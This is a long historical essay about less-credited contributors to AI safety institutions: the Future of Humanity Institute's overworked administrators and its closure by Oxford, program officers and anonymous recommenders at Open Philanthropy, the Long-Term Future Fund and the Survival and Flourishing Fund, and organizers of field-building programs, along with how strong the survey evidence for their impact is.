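The administrators of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford have had more recognition than those of the Singularity Institute, whose office work historians have to piece together from tax returns and old comments. This is because FHI colleagues wrote about them when the institute closed on April 16, 2024. The institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), quotes Nick Bostrom on the "heroic efforts" of the core administrative team. Bostrom calls those efforts "an important part of the story" and suspects that even FHI's own researchers never fully appreciated them.

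Anders Sandberg was one of FHI's first researchers and stayed until it closed. He presents the report as an oral history from some of FHI's members and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Oxford's repository gives a deposit date of April 12, 2024, so he finished the report while the university was closing the institute. Unlike a tax return, testimony like this can show what the work was like, but friendship, grief and old quarrels affect what people say.

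### Where the credit appears

Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, with desks crammed in wherever they would fit. Sandberg calls it a miracle that the operations staff kept things on track as well as they did. He says that most of the really successful ones also joined discussions and helped write papers.

Bostrom's statement praises the administrators and gives three examples, all by first name. Andrew tackled his inbox over the weekends. Carrick arrived with a degree from Yale Law School and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. Tanya worked days of 21 or 22 hours for weeks on end. Their full names appear in the captions to two photographs, one a group portrait that includes Tanya Singh and Carrick Flynn, and the other showing Andrew Snyder-Beattie posting copies of *Superintelligence* with Bostrom in 2014. Sandberg also gives Snyder-Beattie's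 full name when he describes a paper that Snyder-Beattie wrote with two researchers on the natural rate of human extinction, but a reader could easily miss that this is the same Andrew whom Bostrom praises.

Sandberg tells the report's best-known anecdote in a parenthesis and attributes it only to "one of our administrators". After a funder and the university had both approved a small grant, the administrator had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached an account that FHI could spend from. The administrator turned this into a joke unit of effort, "the Oxford". The day after the closure, Pablo (2024) posted excerpts on the EA Forum under the report's own title, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Flynn wrote in the comments that he had dealt with the 308 emails.

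Heather Bradshaw-Martin helped set up the institute, according to a caption in the appendix of pictures (page 68). She worked at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared offices with FHI in FHI's first years. The picture shows a page of her notebook where she brainstormed names for the institute, and Sandberg remarks that "she and Nick chose the right one". In his main account of the founding, Sandberg credits Bostrom and dwells on the first donor, James Martin. The caption is too short to show how much Bradshaw-Martin did or whether her help went beyond thinking of names.

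Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gets more recognition. In the main text, Sandberg calls him "our very capable administrator" and jokes that nobody else was known to be able to work on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge. Sandberg writes that Ó hÉigeartaigh was instrumental in creating Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012 and studies threats to humanity's survival, and that he became its founding executive director. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since said that he took the post somewhat reluctantly, at Bostrom's encouragement. He also co-wrote a 2014 FHI report on the risks of new technologies with six others, so his career doesn't fit a neat division between thinkers and support staff. But the passage about him concerns the founding of an institute, which historians usually record anyway, and doesn't describe his day-to-day work in FHI's office.

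In his acknowledgments, Sandberg thanks funders, researchers, associates, staff, students, visitors and friends without naming anyone, so researchers get no more individual credit there than administrators. But his footnotes cite the researchers' papers throughout, and he had no similar way to cite administrative work such as visa applications or payroll.

The journalist Tom Ough has written FHI's history twice, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, for the magazine Asterisk, and in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter. Both draw on Sandberg's report, so comparing them with it shows which administrators Ough kept.

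| Person | In Sandberg's report | In Ough's two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Heather Bradshaw-Martin | Helped set up FHI and choose its name (picture caption) | Absent; Bostrom chose the name |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Administrator, then founding director at Cambridge (main text) | A former staff member who criticized FHI |
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | First name for office work, full name for research | Absent |
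| Carrick Flynn | First name for volunteering, no name for the emails | No name |
| Tanya Singh | First name for her long days, full name in a caption | Full name, with several quotations |

In the book, Bostrom tells the Yale story again but calls the volunteer "some guy" who began as an unpaid intern and replaced the paper in the coffee machine. Flynn's first name, which appeared in the 2024 version, is missing from this 2025 one. Bostrom may have left it out, or Ough may have cut it. The retelling helped Singh, however, because Ough interviewed her, and her own account seems to have done more for her place in the story than Bostrom's tribute did.

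### What the administrators say themselves

Singh had already described her job in July 2018, long before FHI closed, in *Tanya Singh on ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers that do good. She had degrees in computer science and management and had worked for a consulting firm, an Indian online retailer and the educational nonprofit Khan Academy. When she looked for a job at an organization concerned with AI, FHI's website listed only research posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site was more encouraging to people with operations skills, so she wrote there. Matthew Graves put her in touch with FHI, a favor that would probably have gone unrecorded if she hadn't mentioned it.

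She joined in 2017 as a temporary administrator on a team of five. Within about four months the others had moved to different roles, and for five or six months she was the only operations person at an institute of around 20 people. She handled Bostrom's email, travel and press requests, ran the hiring process, and looked after the website for a time. She called it the hardest job she had ever had. Her colleagues were kind about the work that didn't get done, but she blamed herself for all of it.

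Singh told Wiblin and Harris that her long hours came from her own obsessive nature, that the job didn't require them, and that she had sometimes worked three extra hours without adding any value. She was speaking about her first year, though, and the 22-hour days may have come later, since Ough places them in the institute's last years, when FHI could rarely hire. After Singh left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

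She also said such work gets little credit because an improvement in operations might reduce errors by a fraction of a percent, which is hard to boast about, and because few people in an organization see enough of the work to notice.

In the forum discussion that Pablo started, Flynn confirmed that the 22-hour days were no exaggeration. But he had mixed feelings about the "veneration" of FHI's operations staff, because their sacrifices later had terrible consequences for their health, their families and sometimes their careers. He didn't want others to copy them. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed. He wrote that FHI had praised people for working absurdly long hours when it should have fixed a clearly dysfunctional situation, and that this was one of his reasons for leaving.

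Both men had good reason to dislike the hero stories, since they had done the work. Their objection also changes how Bostrom's tribute reads. He presents the long days as a sign of his staff's quality, but they are equally a sign that the office was understaffed. A collective history would give administrators more credit, but credit would not have fixed the understaffing that left Singh short of sleep.

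### The grant that FHI could not spend

A grant made in 2018 is better evidence of whether administration affected the research than tributes, which can't show this. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million that year, from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The grant was about three times what FHI had received between 2005 and 2016 from its main early backers, the Oxford Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors. Sandberg says, in a parenthesis like the one containing the story of the 308 emails, that a large part of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring and later froze it.

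Sandberg doesn't say how much was unspent. An anonymous commenter on the EA Forum put it at £10 million or more in 2020 but cited only Sandberg's sentence, so the figure is a guess.

FHI had a famous director, a research agenda and a willing donor, which are the things a founder-centered history emphasizes, but it still could not hire the people it wanted. Yudkowsky thought that better management at the Singularity Institute had to wait for more money, whereas FHI had the money and left much of it unused because it lacked administrative support.

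The grant is weaker evidence about FHI's own office, because the bottleneck was in the faculty and even an excellent administrator may be unable to reverse a freeze. Faster hiring would not have used up all the money either, since Sandberg also complains that applicants were often too narrow in their interests. FHI started a two-year program for young researchers in 2018 partly for that reason. The grant does show that weak administration somewhere in the chain can stop research that already has funding. From that one can infer that Singh, Flynn and the others prevented similar losses in other years, but not how large those losses would have been.

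Other projects ran into the same obstacle. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who had led a forecasting project during the first wave of Covid-19, wanted to extend it worldwide and warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money was for outside software engineers. Ough reports that the expansion never happened. FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and has done well as an independent organization.

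An unnamed member quoted in Sandberg's report takes the opposite view, that FHI depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that "some random administrator or manager" who copied its structure would produce only an imitation. This plausibly explains why FHI had good ideas, but it says little about why the institute lasted 19 years after starting with three years of funding, or why it closed.

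### Who was to blame

Sandberg writes that faculty bureaucracy gradually suffocated the Future of Humanity Institute, and Flynn writes more bluntly that Oxford killed it. The closing statement on the institute's website gives an account similar to Sandberg's. The faculty froze fundraising and hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

But Sandberg also has a section on FHI's own failures, in which he concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics, made serious missteps in its messages to other parts of the university, and struggled to replace its informal structure as it grew. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who led the program for young researchers, had made related criticisms in a letter when he resigned in August 2021. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own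 research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter, which he later showed to Ough, carries weight because he wrote it when FHI could still have changed course, and before anyone needed to explain a closure. Somebody passed it to the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was harsher. Another commenter on Pablo's post had wondered whether "garden variety incompetence" at Oxford was to blame. Ó hÉigeartaigh instead applied the phrase to Bostrom's handling of the faculty, which he thought was probably the biggest cause of the outcome.

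Ó hÉigeartaigh's view rests on four years of dealing with the faculty. When he arrived in 2011, he recalled, people at FHI regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they wanted to do. He began meeting the man monthly and found that nearly everything FHI wanted was possible if it followed a procedure it had been ignoring or told somebody who needed to know. The minor offenses that Ough collected fit his account. FHI's staff used Gmail when they were supposed to use Outlook, traveled without risk assessments, and once bought a guest a SIM card that nobody canceled, so the faculty kept paying for it.

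Ó hÉigeartaigh had done this diplomatic work himself and may overrate what it could achieve. Flynn, who did similar work for three and a half years, divided the blame differently. Their accounts conflict less than they seem to, though, because Ó hÉigeartaigh was describing the early 2010s. He acknowledged that the relationship might have been beyond repair by the time of the freezes, when each side was thoroughly tired of the other.

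FHI's growth would have strained even a friendly relationship with the faculty that housed it. FHI became larger than the faculty, which by Bostrom's description was used to hiring one philosopher to teach a subject for 40 years. According to Ough, when staff brainstormed threats to FHI in 2019, many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Bostrom therefore had about a year's warning, though he may not have been able to act on it.

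The Global Priorities Institute worked on similarly large questions in the same faculty and outlived FHI, so the faculty's rules alone can't explain the closure. Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand, which may mean it tested the rules less often.

Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and that a racist email he wrote in 1996, made public in 2023, played no part in the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. In its statement to Ough, it mentioned only a regular review of how best to organize research. Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment.

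Neither of Ough's versions quotes anyone who worked in the faculty's office, and Bostrom's tribute compares his own team favorably with "the typical university administrators". But Ó hÉigeartaigh got to know the head of administration, whose name he thought was Tom, though he wasn't certain. The administrator went on to work overtime regularly to help FHI meet its deadlines, and one Easter Monday he sorted out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

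## What grant records show about program officers

A program officer at Open Philanthropy had to investigate and argue for the £13.3 million grant to the Future of Humanity Institute, which left part of the money unspent. Program officers help decide which people and ideas get money, so a history without them leaves out their decisions as well as their work.

### How a funder makes a grant

Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, describes five steps in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*:

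1. A staff member called the grant investigator spots a promising person or organization and has a first conversation with them. If still interested, the investigator writes a short case for a manager or another senior colleague.
2. If the colleague agrees, the investigator asks about the plan, its likely problems and what the recipient would do with larger or smaller sums. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the recipient's time.
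3. The investigator writes a fuller case, and senior leaders discuss it and decide, often within two weeks.
4. A grants team collects the paperwork. A legally separate body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, then makes its own checks and pays.
5. The investigator asks for news of the project, commonly every six months, and begins a new investigation if the grant is up for renewal.

Coefficient finds most recipients itself and only occasionally invites open applications, so it matters whom the investigators know. Some senior staff also have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants, which don't need the standard approval.

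Carrick Flynn's 308 emails at FHI were part of the fourth step, on the recipient's side. Universities outside the United States still wait longest for payment, with a median of 76 days in 2024, compared with 22 for American nonprofits.

More than 99.5% of the grants that leaders approve in the third step are eventually paid, so the real decision comes before the outside payer gets involved. The investigator's write-ups from that stage go to colleagues, not the public, and a proposal that fails in the first three steps normally leaves no public record. A successful proposal is listed in an online database, typically within a few months, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Historians can therefore study what officers supported but not what they turned down, which is a serious gap because turning people down is a large part of the job.

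### The names on Open Philanthropy's pages

Open Philanthropy used to name a "grant investigator" on its grant pages. It listed Daniel Dewey for a 2018 grant of $100,000 to AI Impacts, a small research group. The grant was discretionary, so Dewey's own judgment probably counted for more than usual. Open Philanthropy listed both Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra for a later grant of $50,000 to the same group. It listed Claire Zabel for a June 2018 grant of $150,000 to MIRI, which planned to pay stipends to programmers moving into AI safety.

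Historians can learn less about the officers' reasoning from these pages than they might expect. Each page carried a note that the investigators had reviewed it but not written it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the investigator approved text drafted by communications staff, who were not credited on the page even though the officer was named.

Open Philanthropy seems to have stopped naming program officers in its grant records before it changed its name. Older pages began with the investigator, but Longterm Wiki's copy of the entry for a $2.9 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in July 2023 begins with the sum and the purpose. The entry for a November 2024 grant in Longterm Wiki's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* (2026) begins the same way. The wiki may have dropped a line in copying, but two such entries, 16 months apart,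 suggest a change of policy.

Coefficient Giving stopped writing summary pages for its grants in mid-2025. It says the old ones are still available, but when Longterm Wiki tried the address of a 2019 grant to MIRI, it reached only a general page about Coefficient's funds. In its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, Coefficient still promises recipients that the website will broadly outline why it funded them. The officers now appear mainly as heads of programs. Zabel, for instance, is listed as a program lead on the AI fund's page, *Navigating Transformative AI*. Readers will struggle to find out who investigated a recent grant.

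Even in 2018, another organization's description of the same grant could omit the officer's name. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz give, has its own page for the stipend grant, which lists the recipient, date, amount and purpose but doesn't mention Zabel.

### One officer and one grant

MIRI's grants show how far a historian can follow a program officer's work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 despite strong reservations. The funder's technical advisors doubted MIRI's main research program, a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, and agreed it was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. According to a summary on Pablo Stafforini's website, Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because MIRI had been early to describe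 the problem of giving machines the right values, and partly because its research might improve.

In October 2017 the funder recommended a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* lists Nick Beckstead as the investigator. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, about three-quarters of MIRI's 2015 spending. According to Good Ventures, MIRI expected to use most of it for salaries, including those of support staff.

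Open Philanthropy did not name an individual officer for the later grants. Its page for February 2019 credits a "Committee for Effective Altruism Support" for a grant of about $2.65 million. According to Open Philanthropy, the same committee's pooled judgments set the amount of a 2020 grant of $7.7 million, by far the largest of the series.

In 2024 MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy. Deep learning had greatly advanced AI by then, so the advisors' doubts of 2016 look sound. That doesn't make the grants a mistake, because they kept MIRI going long enough to campaign on policy in 2024. They also paid for several years of research that the funder had found hard to assess.

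The grant record names Beckstead as the investigator of a grant more than seven times the size of the previous one, but his part in the decision is uncertain. He may have persuaded skeptical colleagues to make the grant, or he may have written up a decision they had largely made already. The internal write-up would probably show which, but only the text by the communications staff is public.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund stopped giving reasons

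For a time Beckstead was also the only manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which collected donations and gave small grants, many of them to individuals and new projects. The EA Forum post *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* complained that managers of two sister funds had responded to donors' questions about unspent money but Beckstead had not.

A team later took over. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)* lists its 2021 members as Asya Bergal (chair), Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Oliver Habryka, with Luisa Rodriguez as a guest. The managers published payout reports that explained why they made their grants. Of the three funders discussed here, this one came closest to making its officers' reasoning public.

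In November 2021, *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021) announced that applicants no longer had to agree to a public report. According to the post, opting out would very rarely hurt the chances of individuals and new organizations, though it might slightly hurt those of established organizations. A fund manager explained on the forum that several people hadn't applied because they didn't want a public report. Some people might worry about future employers, for example, or need money for mental health support.

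The fund then replaced the reports with a database that gave the project, recipient and amount of each grant, but not the managers' reasons. This was largely to save labor. The announcement, *EA Funds has a public grants database*, called the old reports excellent but said they took time that managers should spend evaluating grants. One commenter recommended hiring a man who made graphs of such data, and mentioned that he had applied for funding without success. The database omits refusals, so his application appears only in that comment.

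From 2017 the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of roughly $42,000 each, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. When the fund closed in 2026, its outgoing lead didn't want a new team to inherit the name. The lead wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement".

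Fund managers have an obvious interest in believing this, but Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, drew a similar conclusion from outside. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it declined to apply its assessment of the old fund to the successor, partly because the team was new. If both are right, program officers are less replaceable than a founder-centered history implies.

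Administrators affected the managers' decisions too. The Centre for Effective Altruism housed the fund and carried its legal risk. The outgoing lead admitted to adjusting "what I was willing to consider" to suit the Centre's operations, since grants to individuals, companies and policy projects could be legally awkward. Some promising applicants may have gone unfunded because of these administrators, who are not named in the grant records.

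### Anonymous recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving. For its main grant rounds, it invites outside evaluators, called recommenders, rather than relying on permanent program officers. It lets the recommenders stay anonymous.

Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar given to an applicant would do. In an earlier $9.6 million round, recommenders did this with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the point where more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. Software then allocated each recommender's share of the budget $1,000 at a time, each time to the applicant for whom that recommender valued it most. Tallinn and the other funders decided the size of the shares.

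An applicant therefore needs one enthusiastic supporter more than broad approval. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) warns that the results do not represent the recommenders' average opinion. It marks grants that a recommender wanted to disown publicly. The Charter Cities Institute's $119,000 grant has two such marks but stayed on the list.

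Six of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders gave their names in 2024, and nine of twelve did in 2025. The nine included Nate Soares of MIRI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, who had moved from handling grants to advising on them. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each recommendation by group, or "track", but not by person.

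One of these groups, the Freedom Track, had three recommenders, one of them anonymous. The fund expected the group to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the group recommended $13.99 million, about 41% of the round's total. Outsiders can't tell how much of that the anonymous recommender was responsible for.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also has a committee that makes grants nobody applied for. The fund's *Initiative Committee* names Tallinn and two advisors, Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, but leaves the two to five voting members anonymous.

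### The officers and the money

The table collects the main names from the three funders' records.

| Funder | Period | People and roles |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 to about 2020 | Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey, Claire Zabel, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, investigators |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Claire Zabel, a program lead |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Early years | Nick Beckstead, sole manager |
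| Long-Term Future Fund | 2021 | Asya Bergal, chair; Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Oliver Habryka, managers |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Until 2026 | Caleb Parikh, lead; Oliver Habryka, manager |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 and 2025 | Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson, among the recommenders in both rounds |

The table lists program officers without ranking them. The Open Philanthropy names come from grants to MIRI and AI Impacts, so officers who worked mainly with universities or policy groups are missing. The table also doesn't identify anyone for 2015 and 2016, when Open Philanthropy was just beginning to spend on AI safety.

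Some people, including Beckstead, served more than one funder. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund had a history of overlapping staff, which they were trying to end in 2023. Habryka managed the Long-Term Future Fund and was a recommender in the $9.6 million round. He recently started Lightcone Commons, a platform expected to distribute between $15 million and $25 million in its first round. He also leads Lightcone Infrastructure, for which Tallinn's recommenders proposed $1.3 million in 2025.

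The rules of the $9.6 million round barred recommenders from funding any group with which they had a conflict of interest. The 2025 figures are at least consistent with such a rule, since Soares belonged to the Main Track, which recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million.

Program officers influence large sums. A database of events in the history of AI safety, published in July 2026, lists about $764 million in itemized grants between 2005 and mid-2026. The largest category was field-building, which includes training programs and received $326.1 million, or 43% of the total. A history that covers only ideas would therefore leave out what funders spent the most on.

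Both figures are rough. The field-building total includes large government programs, such as the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, so foundation officers directed only part of it. The database itemizes $177 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy's annual totals for AI safety add up to about $304.5 million. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview of the main funders, could not establish how much Coefficient had given to AI safety in grants it didn't publish.

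The database's charts show money going from funders to areas of research but omit the program officers in between. Adding them would be difficult now that the largest funder no longer lists their names with its grants.

### Hidden labor and hidden power

Program officers fit the definition of invisible labor fairly well. Others depend on their reading, interviewing and checking, and hardly anyone outside the funder sees it. But they also have hidden power, because the people affected by a decision can't find out who made it or why. An officer whom historians forget loses some credit, as a forgotten payroll clerk does, but also avoids questions from the researchers who didn't get the money.

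This is a strong objection to just adding program officers to a list of unsung contributors. Officers should have to explain their decisions, and historians who praised their long hours would be thanking them instead. Accountability matters more because the field is small. A commenter on the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund expected many recipients of its remaining money to be friends or former colleagues of the people giving it out. He thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if people acknowledged it. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, an earlier chair conceded that the community had "fairly little insight" into how the fund operated.

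Open Philanthropy chose not to disclose some grants because recipients lived under governments that persecute people who run charitable projects, because political opponents could use the information, or because recipients wanted privacy. In 2023 it stopped naming most individual recipients and removed some names from old pages.

Confidentiality also makes it easier to be candid. An investigator can tell a manager that a founder is disorganized, but would probably soften this if the founder would read it. Rejected applicants benefit too, since a published refusal might put off the next funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders publish their own evaluations if they respect applicants' privacy and don't expose anonymous colleagues. It also discourages outsiders from trying to identify anonymous recommenders, because they gave their time expecting to stay anonymous.

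Most of these reasons are about protecting applicants and recipients, however, and do much less to justify withholding officers' names. In 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy named Beckstead and repeated its doubts about MIRI's research without revealing anything about anyone it had rejected. Keeping recommenders anonymous is easier to defend, because some good evaluators might refuse to serve if disappointed applicants knew whom to blame. Qualified people are already scarce. The head of EA Funds, which included the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in the 2023 update that hiring fund managers had been difficult.

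Naming only the investigator could also be unfair, because senior staff approve most grants and a junior officer might be blamed for a superior's decision. An accurate record would list who investigated, who approved and who paid for each grant, and note any dissent, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its marks.

The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, has promised to resume explaining some grants publicly. Its quarterly reports will list a sample of grants with the reasons for them, and will count private grants only in the totals. A full-time team will write the reports, which may help, because the old ones ended when part-time managers ran out of time.

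## What participants say about organizers and training programs

Field-building gets more grant money than any other part of AI safety, but grant records contain little about organizers' daily work. Organizers and the people they helped have described that work in reports, funding appeals, survey answers and forum comments. These accounts are good evidence of what the work involved and who was grateful for it, but much weaker evidence of how the field would have developed without it.

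### Four programs

AI Safety Camp began because Linda Linsefors wanted people to work with. At an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017, she looked for what she called a "multiplayer solution", one that would also help others in her position. According to the report she co-wrote after the first camp, Tom McGrath overheard her describing the idea, and she met Remmelt Ellen while couchsurfing. Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson soon found the project's Facebook group, and all of them were volunteers.

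The organizers planned a small pilot camp on Gran Canaria, in an apartment for 12. Then 32 people applied, so they booked a whole hostel and lost three months of planning time. Five research teams worked there from April 12 to 22, 2018. Schoots ran the interviews and the program, and Ellen handled logistics. Anne Wissemann looked after supplies and, with Ben Sancetta, helped participants with personal troubles. The camp cost €11,572, not counting some things the organizers paid for themselves. Most of the organizers were exhausted afterward, and a few participants took over the next camp, in Prague.

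AI Safety Camp's statistics list six organizers for its first event. The list omits Karol Kubicki, who did most of the work of arranging the venue, and Maia Pasek, who suggested the island and died before the camp began.

AI Safety Camp ran seven more editions, and its first eight had 251 participants in total. Some of its grants had come from money given by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed, the organizers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it, including a year's pay for three staff. Linsefors and Ellen then worked without pay to run an edition for 130 people. In their appeal for donations, the camp's two remaining organizers gave their own names and track records but referred to the colleague who had left only as "our ops coordinator".

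Linsefors also announced AI Safety Support in November 2020, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support* page. It offered newcomers a newsletter, an online chat group, free health coaching and a legal home for their grants, and JJ Hepburn later ran it. When Hepburn announced that it was on an indefinite pause, one user thanked Hepburn for these services and added that they had probably used others without knowing who provided them.

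The organization closed in July 2023. Hepburn kept the announcement short because, Hepburn wrote, a longer explanation would never get written. The reasons came out only when readers asked. Hepburn was burned out, and the organization had run out of money during a long wait for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. Hepburn didn't know that the fund was short of money too. A donor who could have paid for another year didn't know either, and took the delay as a sign that the fund had found something wrong with the organization.

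MATS, a mentoring program for new researchers, started as a side project of full-time students at Stanford. Ryan Kidd, who had co-organized an effective altruism group in Queensland during his physics doctorate, took part in the pilot. He then sent one of the organizers a document on how to improve the program, and has led it with Christian Smith since late 2022. A cohort now has about 60 fellows. The Stanford students are harder to trace, since *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) and the career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* (80,000 Hours, 2026) both mention them without naming them.

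BlueDot Impact, founded in 2021, teaches people about AI safety and helps them find jobs in the field. It has seven staff. According to 80,000 Hours, it has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. It acknowledges in a footnote that this estimate ignores the course facilitators who are not on the staff.

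### Students who pass it on

Much of the work happens in university groups, run by students who leave when they graduate. When Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, arrived at Harvard, it had no formal AI safety group. He joined seven to ten people who met each week in a dining hall to talk about threats to humanity's survival. Older students pressed him to apply for things, including a training camp that led to an internship. After they graduated, he ran the group himself.

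Wu told Bergal that these students' belief in him had made a real difference. In the published quotation, "students at HAIST" (the group's initials) appears in square brackets and may have replaced names he gave. Adam Kaufman credits the same group, and a conversation in a hot tub at one of its retreats, for his job at the research organization Redwood Research. He names the researcher he talked to, Buck Shlegeris, but not whoever organized the retreat.

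The influence of even famous books can depend on the people who hand them out. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organization Apollo Research, became interested in AI safety after a stranger handing out books gave him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. A founder-centered history would rightly credit Bostrom, the book's author, but the person who gave Hobbhahn the book also helped.

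### Where the 60% comes from

According to 80,000 Hours, the funder Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, and over 60% cited a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path.

In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff of policy and research organizations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents listed, without prompts, the four most important influences on their current career path, which could be anything, including "my partner". According to Bergal, 60% of them listed at least one program or organization that her team was funding.

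So not all respondents worked on AI, and some did not yet work in the field. The figure also counts only projects that this one funder supported, so the share who listed any organizer's project could be higher. The table gives some individual answers.

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and related conferences | 38 | 12% |
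| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online course | 5 | 2% |

University groups came up more than twice as often as Yudkowsky's writing and nearly seven times as often as Bostrom's, which is hard to square with a history centered on those two writers. But the university figure combines many groups, while each writer is one person, and students in those groups presumably read individual writers too. The low figures for MATS and the online course are partly due to when people answered, since the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022.

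The table also lists writers by name but organizers only by what they ran. The people who ran the university groups appear as "university group", and the people who ran EA Global, including Amy Labenz, appear as a conference.

Bergal cautions that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do field-building, and that people who knew a funder was asking may have thought first of the projects it funded. Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, had run a similar invitation-only survey of about 200 people in 2020 to guide grants. Neither survey could reach people who met an organizer and lost interest. 80,000 Hours, which repeats the 60% figure as evidence that field-building works, came second in the survey.

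### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a student takes a course, gets a job in AI safety and says that the course changed her life. She may be right, but she may also have signed up because she had already decided to work on AI, and would soon have found another way in. Her survey answer records what she believes the course did for her, but she did not observe what would have happened without it.

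Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient, was more careful than most in her estimate. She thought being around people at Oxford who took AI safety seriously had sped her up by perhaps six months, which is a real contribution but not the same as creating her career.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, examined 17 training programs and found that none had published a comparison with people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS was among the more open, and 30% of the alumni who responded said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people that keen would have gone into research anyway. Even if the program did get someone a job, another applicant might have done that job equally well.

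The easiest way to estimate a training program's effect would be to check where applicants who narrowly missed admission are 18 months later. If selection near the cutoff is close to random, their outcomes show roughly what would have happened to the accepted applicants without the program. Each program is too small to do this well alone, so several would have to pool their records.

Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into the field faster. When others proposed choosing fellows partly at random, he objected that time is short and that every cohort matters. This is a fair objection to a randomized trial, but it doesn't apply to checking what became of applicants MATS has already rejected. He also said that Coefficient had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Those results might answer many of the questions about MATS's impact.

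The closest thing to an outside check is Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, from January 2024. Its researchers looked up 101 participants from three online editions and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety only after the camp. Eight of those had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields and had plausibly changed course. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Arb Research estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became safety researchers because of the camp.

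That estimate has no comparison group either. The camp commissioned it, and Arb's directors are alumni of the camp. The report uses one of them as its example of a typical researcher the camp produced. These ties gave Arb some reason to be generous, but its estimate is still much lower than the share of people who tend to call such programs important.

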